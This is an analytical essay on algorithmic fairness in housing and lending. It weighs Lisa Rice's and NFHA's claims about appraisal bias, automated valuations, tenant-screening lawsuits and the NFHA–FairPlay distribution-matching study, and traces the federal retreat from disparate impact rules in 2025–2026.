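AEI rebuilt the Brookings model and added a control for the average credit score of each neighbourhood's residents, which turned the gap of 21.8% into a surplus of 0.3%. Peter concluded that Brookings had mistaken class for race. He also reported similar gaps between richer and poorer neighbourhoods that are almost entirely White, and asked why so few Black buyers were taking the 23% discount if homes in Black neighbourhoods really sold at one.

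The last argument is weak because a low price is a bargain only if the buyer can expect to sell for more, and in the example above the buyer could not. The credit score result is more serious. According to American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data*, policymakers had largely ignored it while the Brookings figure spread through government reports.

At the hearing, Rice answered that appraisers do not use credit scores, so it would be wrong to use the scores to explain their valuations. This misses the point, because the Brookings gap is in market value, which is affected by what residents can afford. She also said that credit scores are highly correlated with race, so controlling for them explains away a real disparity. Peter replied that the Federal Reserve had found credit scores to be race-blind, and that Brookings itself controlled for the share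 of single mothers, which also correlates with race.

Rice's argument is the stronger one here, but it is not strong enough to support the 23% estimate. The Fed found that credit scores do not act as a stand-in for race when they predict default. That finding doesn't show whether past discrimination lowered the scores, and neither do the mortgage studies that hold credit scores constant. Low home values may also lower credit scores, because owners with little equity have less to borrow against in an emergency and so miss more payments. Controlling for credit scores would then remove some of the effect the control is supposed to isolate. Still, adding one variable moved the estimate by 22 percentage points, so the original 23 controls had plainly left out something important. With class held equal, race could account for anywhere from none to most of the 23% gap.

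Studies of actual appraisals are also hard to interpret. Freddie Mac examined more than 12 million appraisals for home purchases. It found, according to NCRC's *Faulty Foundations*, that appraisals came in below the agreed price for 12.5% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods, 15.4% in majority-Latino ones and 7.4% in majority-White ones. Peter says that Freddie Mac used no controls, and that with a full set of controls the gap between majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods disappears and the gap for majority-Latino ones halves.

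Both witnesses cited a Fannie Mae study of 1.8 million refinancing appraisals in support of their positions. Peter stressed that undervaluation showed no notable racial pattern, and that Black owners received appraisals only slightly below the estimates from automated valuation models. Rice stressed that appraisers more often overvalued White-owned homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods. They did so by choosing comparables from further away when closer ones were available.

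### Can an accurate price be biased?

Rice would call the AVM's estimate biased even if the house in the example sold for exactly the predicted $240,000, because discrimination helped set the price. Sherman thought that was unfair to appraisers. If a house is going to sell for $300,000, he said, an appraiser can't value it at $400,000 because racism put the rubbish dump nearby. Pledger Bishop, president of the Appraisal Institute, likewise said any systemic bias was in the sales themselves.

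A lender can hardly avoid Sherman's answer, because it uses the valuation to estimate what it could recover if the borrower defaults. If the AVM valued the house at $300,000 when it would sell for only $240,000, a buyer might borrow $270,000 and owe more than the home was worth from the first day. Rice herself told the House Committee on Financial Services that "Accurate appraisals are what we want", neither too low nor too high.

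She replies that the "market price" depends partly on judgment, because somebody has to draw the neighbourhood's boundary and pick the comparables. Korver-Glenn's interviews with appraisers, which Rice quotes, suggest that race can affect both. One White appraiser thought an area was improving "because of all the Mexican people moving out". Rice objects to limiting comparables to the same undervalued neighbourhood when similar homes in comparable White areas sell for more. She also wants alternatives to comparable sales, and points to home insurers, who moved towards measuring rooms and materials.

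Those proposals have a drawback that she does not address. Fannie Mae found that comparables from further away did produce higher values in Black neighbourhoods, but it classed the results as overvaluations. Whether they were errors or corrections depends on the question that Rice and Sherman disagree about. Her first objection accurately describes how old prices persist, but it is mainly a complaint about the housing market. A lender cannot fix the market by changing its AVM, at least not without passing the risk to the buyer.

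### Where the models are less accurate

Rice's second objection holds even if the market price is always right. AVMs work best where many similar houses sell often, as in newer suburbs, which tend to be mostly White. She argues that they do worse in neighbourhoods of colour, where homes are older, repairs vary more and owners stay longer. For some loans, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now accept an automated value instead of a traditional appraisal. Rice fears a two-track system in which owners of colour more often have to pay for a human appraisal, which she thinks is also more likely to undervalue their home.

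Her testimony cites no study of AVM accuracy, but research gives this half of the argument some support. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a think tank, reported in 2020 that AVM errors were larger as a percentage of the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Part of the reason is that the same error is a larger percentage of a lower price. An error of $15,000 is 5% of the price of a $300,000 home and 10% of the price of a $150,000 one. In 2022 they found that a difference remained after they accounted for the homes' condition. Larger errors make the automated values less dependable for these owners. They don't establish that the models undervalue the homes, since errors can go in either direction, or that the owners end up paying for more appraisals.

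Peter had his own doubts about automated values. At the hearing he said AEI had found signs of gaming in the appraisal waivers. Borrowers need mortgage insurance when a loan exceeds 80% of the home's value, and right at that threshold the values accepted under waivers were well above appraisers' values. He was comfortable with a private lender using AVMs if it had the capital to cover its mistakes.

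In 2022, Rice complained that no federal standard required automated valuation models (AVMs) to be fair, and she asked Congress to press regulators for one. Six federal agencies issued a rule in 2024 that took effect on 1 October 2025. It requires mortgage lenders and secondary market issuers that use AVMs to have controls meant to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and test random samples. The agencies used their discretion to add a fifth standard, which requires controls designed to comply with non-discrimination law.

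The fifth standard gives Rice less than it might appear to, because it sets no limit on how much a model's error can differ between neighbourhoods and prescribes no test for such differences. It refers lenders to existing law, so whether it can be enforced against a model that never uses race depends heavily on the doctrine of disparate impact, which the federal government now opposes.

### Redfin's minimum price

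Low home values can also limit people's access to real estate services. NFHA and several local groups sued the online estate agency Redfin, which offered its full service only for homes above a minimum price that varied by area. By NFHA's count, Redfin displayed a "No Service" message more often for homes in non-White areas than for homes in White areas.

With a minimum of $250,000, Redfin would have served the owner of the $300,000 house in the example and turned away the owner of the identical one at $240,000. The rule works like the minimum loan amounts that Rice and Swesnik had criticised. A company can defend it by arguing that commission on a cheap house may not cover the cost of selling it. No court ruled on that defence, because the parties settled in April 2022 and Redfin agreed to change its minimum-price policy.

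### Choosing tenants

Tenant screening reports list an applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records, and often also recommend that the landlord accept or decline the applicant. Rice told the Senate that these systems are likely to affect nearly all of the country's 100 million or more renters. In 2023, NFHA had cited research to federal regulators finding that such screening does the most harm to people of colour, immigrants, disabled renters and people with housing vouchers, which pay part of a low-income tenant's rent.

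Rice has two main complaints about how tenant screening systems work. First, the records may be wrong. A screening company can match an applicant to a stranger with the same name, or list a charge but omit its dismissal. Second, the companies disclose little about what goes into a score, how they tested it or how accurate its predictions are, so a rejected applicant has trouble finding any mistake.

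She also objects to the use of arrest records, though her example in the testimony is a mortgage model. She says an arrest does not predict default, so using arrest records harms groups that the police arrest more often and doesn't help the lender. The same reasoning applies to renting if an arrest without a conviction is a poor predictor of how someone will behave as a tenant. It plausibly is, but a plaintiff would have to prove that.

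In Connecticut, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her landlord used CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic tenant-screening product. CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying record without giving the landlord's staff the details. The record was a shoplifting charge that the authorities had since dropped. Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued.

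The facts fit all of Rice's objections, but the plaintiffs lost most of the case. In July 2023, after a trial, the federal judge rejected their fair housing claims. She held that CoreLogic was not liable because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record to screen for and had made the decision. She also found that the plaintiffs had not proved a disparate impact, because their figures on arrests in the general population did not establish CrimSAFE's effect on the people it screened. Arroyo won only on a credit reporting claim, because the company had refused to give her her son's file, and received a few thousand dollars. The plaintiffs appealed that year.

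CoreLogic's screening business had by then become SafeRent Solutions and was facing another lawsuit, this one in Massachusetts. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had been a reliable tenant for many years, but a landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She and other plaintiffs argued that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher, which guaranteed much of the rent. If so, the model was predicting the wrong thing, because a tenant with poor credit is a much smaller risk when a public agency pays most of the rent.

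Also in July 2023, the Massachusetts judge let the main discrimination claims go ahead, although SafeRent, like CoreLogic, argued that the landlord made the final decision. CrimSAFE's customers picked the categories of record to be screened, whereas SafeRent designed the score itself and kept the formula secret. The Connecticut plaintiffs also had to prove their case at trial, while the Massachusetts plaintiffs, at this earlier stage, only had to describe one that could succeed.

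They never had to prove it, because the judge dismissed their claim under the state's consumer protection law and they settled the rest. The court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million without admitting fault and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years, unless an outside organisation validates the score. It could still score applicants without vouchers, including Black and Hispanic applicants with little credit history.

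## 2024 to 2026: whether better design can narrow the gaps

Rice wants lenders to fix their models rather than abandon them. In her May 2021 testimony, she suggested that lenders make a shared pool of loans to people they would normally decline, to learn how those people repay. She repeated her 2019 request that credit files include rent payments. She also wanted developers to have data on race and other protected traits when they build and test a model.

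The loan pool and the rent data would fill gaps in the records, and Blattner and Nelson attribute about half of the accuracy problem to those gaps. Rice (2024) noted in *AI Innovation Explored*, her July testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, that federal regulators had approved two newer credit scores that consider rent, utility and phone bills. Rent data can lower scores as well as raise them, because it includes missed payments.

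Rice developed the third idea with others. *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators*, which the Brookings Institution published in December 2021, asked regulators to say how lenders should test their models and how they may use data on protected traits. Two of Rice's four co-authors, John Merrill and Kareem Saleh, founded FairPlay, a Los Angeles company that sells software for making lending models fairer. In February 2022, Rice and two NFHA colleagues published *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, an audit framework that covers a model from the decision to build it to its use. NFHA's *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026) lists the framework's main tests, which include whether developers chose the least discriminatory model that meets their goal.

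A less discriminatory alternative serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups, and the idea is older than machine learning. Rice told the House in 2024 that NFHA's expert in the Prudential case had found a way to score customers that was less discriminatory than the insurer's.

### The NFHA and FairPlay study

In April 2024, NFHA and FairPlay published *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, which Rice now cites as evidence that better design works. Merrill, Jones and colleagues trained mortgage models to treat racial gaps as a kind of error. FairPlay's staff built the models, and NFHA's staff prepared the data and reviewed the work. The Wells Fargo Foundation helped pay for the experiment.

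CoreLogic supplied 5.9 million records covering 3.8 million loans, combined with federal data on the borrowers' race and sex. The team used loans from 2010 to 2016 so it could follow each one for four years. It trained the models on loans from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016.

Training an ordinary model means adjusting it to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, in this case about whether a borrower will fall 60 days behind within four years. Distribution matching adds a penalty:

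*total loss = prediction error + weight × difference between the groups' scores*

The team measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the whole spread of scores, not just the averages. If P and Q are the two groups' distributions and M is their average, the divergence is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, in which case any cut-off approves the same share of both groups. The team added penalties for score differences affecting several racial groups and women, and tried 100 settings for each type of model. Giving the penalties a small weight leaves the model almost unchanged, while a large weight pushes approval rates together even if the predictions get worse.

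The inputs to the finished model are the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other facts about the loan and the property. They do not include anyone's race.

The adverse impact ratio in the results below is a protected group's approval rate divided by the approval rate for White applicants, so 1 means equal rates. The price gap is the difference in average interest rate between groups, measured in standard deviations.

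| Model | Impact ratio, ordinary | Impact ratio, matched | Price gap, ordinary | Price gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| US, neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Los Angeles, neural network | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### What 13% means

The study's headline gain of 13% is the relative increase in the national neural network's ratio, which rose 10 percentage points, from 0.75 to 0.85.

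Suppose 900 White people and 100 Black people apply for mortgages, and the lender approves 833 of them, about the share the study assumed. If the Black approval rate is 0.75 times the White rate, the lender approves 769 White applicants and 64 Black applicants. At 0.85 times, it approves 761 and 72. The Black approval rate rises by eight points, and the White rate falls by less than one. The gap between the two rates shrinks from about 21 points to 13, a reduction of roughly 40%. According to the study's summary, the method can reduce the disparity by "upwards of 13 percent", which if anything understates the result.

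The team rounded the ratios to the nearest 0.05, so the true rise could be between 5 and 15 points.

The pricing results are less clear. The study's summary reports a reduction of 20% or more, a later passage 15% or more, and the conclusion 13% for underwriting and pricing together. The table lists reductions of up to 50% because it divides each change by the final gap instead of the starting gap. Dividing by the starting gap gives reductions of 33%, 22%, 27% and zero for the four models, so the summary's figure is accurate for three of them.

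But the pricing evidence is weak. The data did not include market interest rates, which largely determine what a mortgage costs, and the team found its pricing models hard to interpret. The models also learned to predict the rates that lenders had charged, so an accurate model would copy any past overcharging.

### What the study leaves open

The data covered only people who had received a mortgage, so Merrill and colleagues treated the lowest-scoring sixth of borrowers as if a lender had turned them down. The data also lacked incomes and employment histories, and the debt-to-income ratio was missing for 59% of the records. The researchers call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with better data.

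The study's evidence that accuracy did not fall is also limited. It measures the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who fell behind as riskier than a random borrower who did not. After rounding, that figure was 0.80 nationally both with and without matching. But the figure is an average over all borrowers, and in the example above as few as 16 decisions in 1,000 change. A model could rank those 16 people much less accurately and the average would barely move. A lender would want to know the default rate among the loans each model approves, which the study does not report.

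A more basic problem is that distribution matching narrows a gap whatever its cause. If a model overstates Black applicants' risk because their good payments are missing from the data, matching tends to correct the error. If the model is accurate, matching makes it less accurate for that group. If it understates their risk, as Elzayn and colleagues found for people who get mortgages, matching tends to increase the error. A society might still choose to narrow the gap on the grounds that government policy helped create it, but that is a different justification from finding good borrowers who were missed because of bad data.

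### How much fairness comes free

Independent research supports part of the study's conclusion. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that for most prediction tasks, many models are nearly equally accurate but can affect different groups quite differently. A lender that adopts the first accurate model it finds may therefore be causing a gap it could have avoided with little loss of accuracy. Merrill and colleagues found many such models in their own data, but also found that after a certain point, further gains in fairness reduced accuracy.

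A good alternative is hard to find because a model that looks fairer on existing data may not be fairer for new applicants, as Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They conclude that no purely numerical definition will work and that the legal standard has to depend on what counts as a reasonable search for alternatives. The FairPlay team was somewhat exposed to this problem because it picked its best models by their results on the test data. That probably matters little with millions of loans, but the Los Angeles sample had only about 65,000.

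The online lender Upstart let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model, and the firm identified an alternative with a smaller gap for Black applicants. By the firm's final report in 2024, the two had still not agreed on how much accuracy an alternative may lose before it stops serving the same business purpose.

### How Rice and NFHA describe the result

NFHA's press release, *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024), opens by saying that such techniques "can eliminate bias in mortgage underwriting", but the study shows only that they can reduce a gap. In the release, Saleh says lenders could raise approval rates for Black and Hispanic buyers by 5% to 13% "with no corresponding increase in risk", which the study did not test.

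Rice is more careful in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence is Necessary for Promoting Inclusive Economic Growth*, an April 2025 essay. She calls the results "quite promising" and describes them as a first phase. She reports that the technique can increase fairness in underwriting by over 13% with no loss of accuracy, and reduce pricing differences by over 20%. Both figures match the study, although the simpler national model gained only about 7% in underwriting. She then writes that with these tools "more credit-worthy people can access loans", but the study had no data on declined applicants, so it could not measure how many creditworthy people lenders are turning away.

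### Race in training and race in decisions

In a December 2025 keynote at the World Summit AI conference in Doha, Rice said that responsibly designed systems "don't rely on protected labels or demographic segmentation" and instead look for patterns that lead to fairer solutions (NFHA, *NFHA President and CEO Lisa Rice Warns of Perils of Unchecked AI*, 2025).

Distribution matching does rely on protected labels, because the training software needs each borrower's race, or at least an estimate of it, to calculate the penalty. Rice has been asking for developers to have such data since 2021. Her remark in Doha is right about the finished model, which evaluates applicants without using their race, but wrong about how NFHA's own method produces that model.

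Using race to train a model is different from using it to decide on an application. A finished distribution-matching model would give an applicant the same score if their recorded race changed from Black to White on the day they applied. If a lender set a lower cut-off for Black applicants, the same change could turn an approval into a denial. In her July 2024 testimony, Rice says that including race as a variable in a model could be disparate treatment. A few pages earlier, she lists adjusting "decision thresholds for different groups" among the techniques for making AI fairer, but she doesn't mention that setting different thresholds by race would raise the same legal problem even more clearly.

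The legal objection to race-aware training is that it only moves the racial choice to an earlier stage. In the example above, eight White applicants lose approvals because developers chose a model for its effect on racial groups. The nearest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

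A lender could reply that New Haven took something away from particular people who had already sat the exam. A lender choosing between models before anyone applies takes nothing away from applicants, and none of them is entitled to the less fair model. That is a good answer, and *Ricci* is an employment case, but courts have not settled the question for lending models.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova raised a technical objection. They showed that a model trained this way can use other facts as substitutes for a trait that is not among its inputs. Their example is a hiring model that learns to select more women by favouring long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women.

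Something similar may have happened in the NFHA study. In the national neural network, matching raised the influence of the wholesale lending channel from about 1% to over 6% and brought the number of housing units in the building into the top ten factors. Neither is an obvious sign of whether someone will repay. Merrill and colleagues regard the new model as a small adjustment to the old one, because credit score and loan size still dominate. They do not report which borrowers within each group gained and which lost, which matters given Lipton and colleagues' result.

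### The call for a federal law

In July 2024, Rice asked Congress for comprehensive AI legislation that would require companies to audit their systems for bias, search regularly for less discriminatory alternatives and replace discriminatory systems with fairer ones. Making companies search for alternatives would be a large change, because in a disparate impact lawsuit the person suing usually has to show that a better alternative exists, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the model. The law would also have to settle the question that divided Relman Colfax and Upstart.

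MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that some others at the hearing warned of the dangers of "rushing legislation". Several witnesses preferred a law based on broad principles. A bipartisan staff report from the committee had just concluded that existing anti-discrimination law covers AI, and Rice agreed with that conclusion. She wanted regulators to say which tests they expect, and complained that they had issued no such guidance since asking for comments in March 2021. In August 2026, NFHA was still asking Congress to build its audit framework into the rules for AI models.

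### The federal retreat

By then the federal government was removing the rules Rice had hoped to build on. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes a statement that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". Trump argued in the order that businesses afraid of being sued over statistical disparities will manage their results by race. Distribution matching is a fairly direct example of that practice.

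The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, decided in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination. In January 2026, it proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations. According to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, HUD says that courts, not agencies, should interpret disparate impact liability. The proposal was not yet final in mid-August. Even a final rule would leave the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in place, so people could still sue over mortgages and rentals, but HUD would do less to help them.

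The CFPB went further with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removing disparate impact from the Act's implementing regulation in its rule of 22 April 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the bureau's reason was that the Act neither mentions disparate impact claims nor contains "effects-based language".

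NFHA and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May. "The statute did not change," Rice said in the announcement (NFHA, 2026). She added that the legal decisions had not changed either, only Washington's commitment. Her point about the decisions is stronger, since regulators had read the Act to cover disparate impact for nearly 50 years. The statute's wording gives better support to the bureau, which says the Act never covered disparate impact. The Supreme Court may well agree, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

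Two of NFHA's co-plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, and the rule threatens demand for their services. The rule may also weaken the legal defence of race-aware training. After *Ricci*, a lender's best justification for adjusting a model by race is that not doing so would risk disparate-impact liability. If the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no such liability, lenders outside the housing market lose that justification.

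The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which the Act allows lenders to create for groups that have trouble getting credit. These programmes can openly use protected traits to decide who qualifies, but for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still use age, religion, marital status or receipt of public assistance under stricter conditions. The rule does not affect programmes run by governments and non-profits. According to NCUA (2026), seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement on 25 August that had encouraged lenders to set up such programmes.

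NFHA says these programmes helped nearly 58,000 people buy homes between 2022 and 2024 through loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In its announcement of the lawsuit, it also credits them with $17.2 billion in economic benefits. But in February, NFHA (2026) had attributed the same $17.2 billion to the two companies' wider housing plans, of which the programmes were only a part. The announcement therefore presumably overstates the programmes' benefits.

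In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which would override state laws against biased AI where they lead companies to deceive consumers. NFHA replied that the commission had not established deception. The FairPlay study suggests that lenders can sometimes narrow gaps without losing accuracy, and where they can, the commission's theory has little bearing. The theory is stronger where a law would require lenders to narrow gaps further and lose accuracy.

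NFHA's August letter cites a 2026 study by Emily Black and colleagues on how lenders' fairness programmes work in practice. The study found that pressure from federal regulators supported much of that work. Without that pressure, lenders may stop looking for alternatives, even where they could have them at no cost.

### The court case and the states

The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The plaintiffs had not asked the court to suspend it while the case is pending, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. An appeal is likely whoever wins.

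In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, said in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains unlawful under their states' civil rights laws. They wrote that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns lenders and landlords in those states that a federal rule change will not protect them from claims under state law.

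Private groups can also still bring cases. In July 2026, NFHA and two Pennsylvania groups settled a complaint against Tenant Turner, a rental software company they accused of restricting access for people with housing vouchers. Rice's organisation could pursue that case because outsiders could see the policy. An applicant who wanted to know whether a lender had passed over a fairer model would need access to the lender's model, or a regulator willing to examine it.
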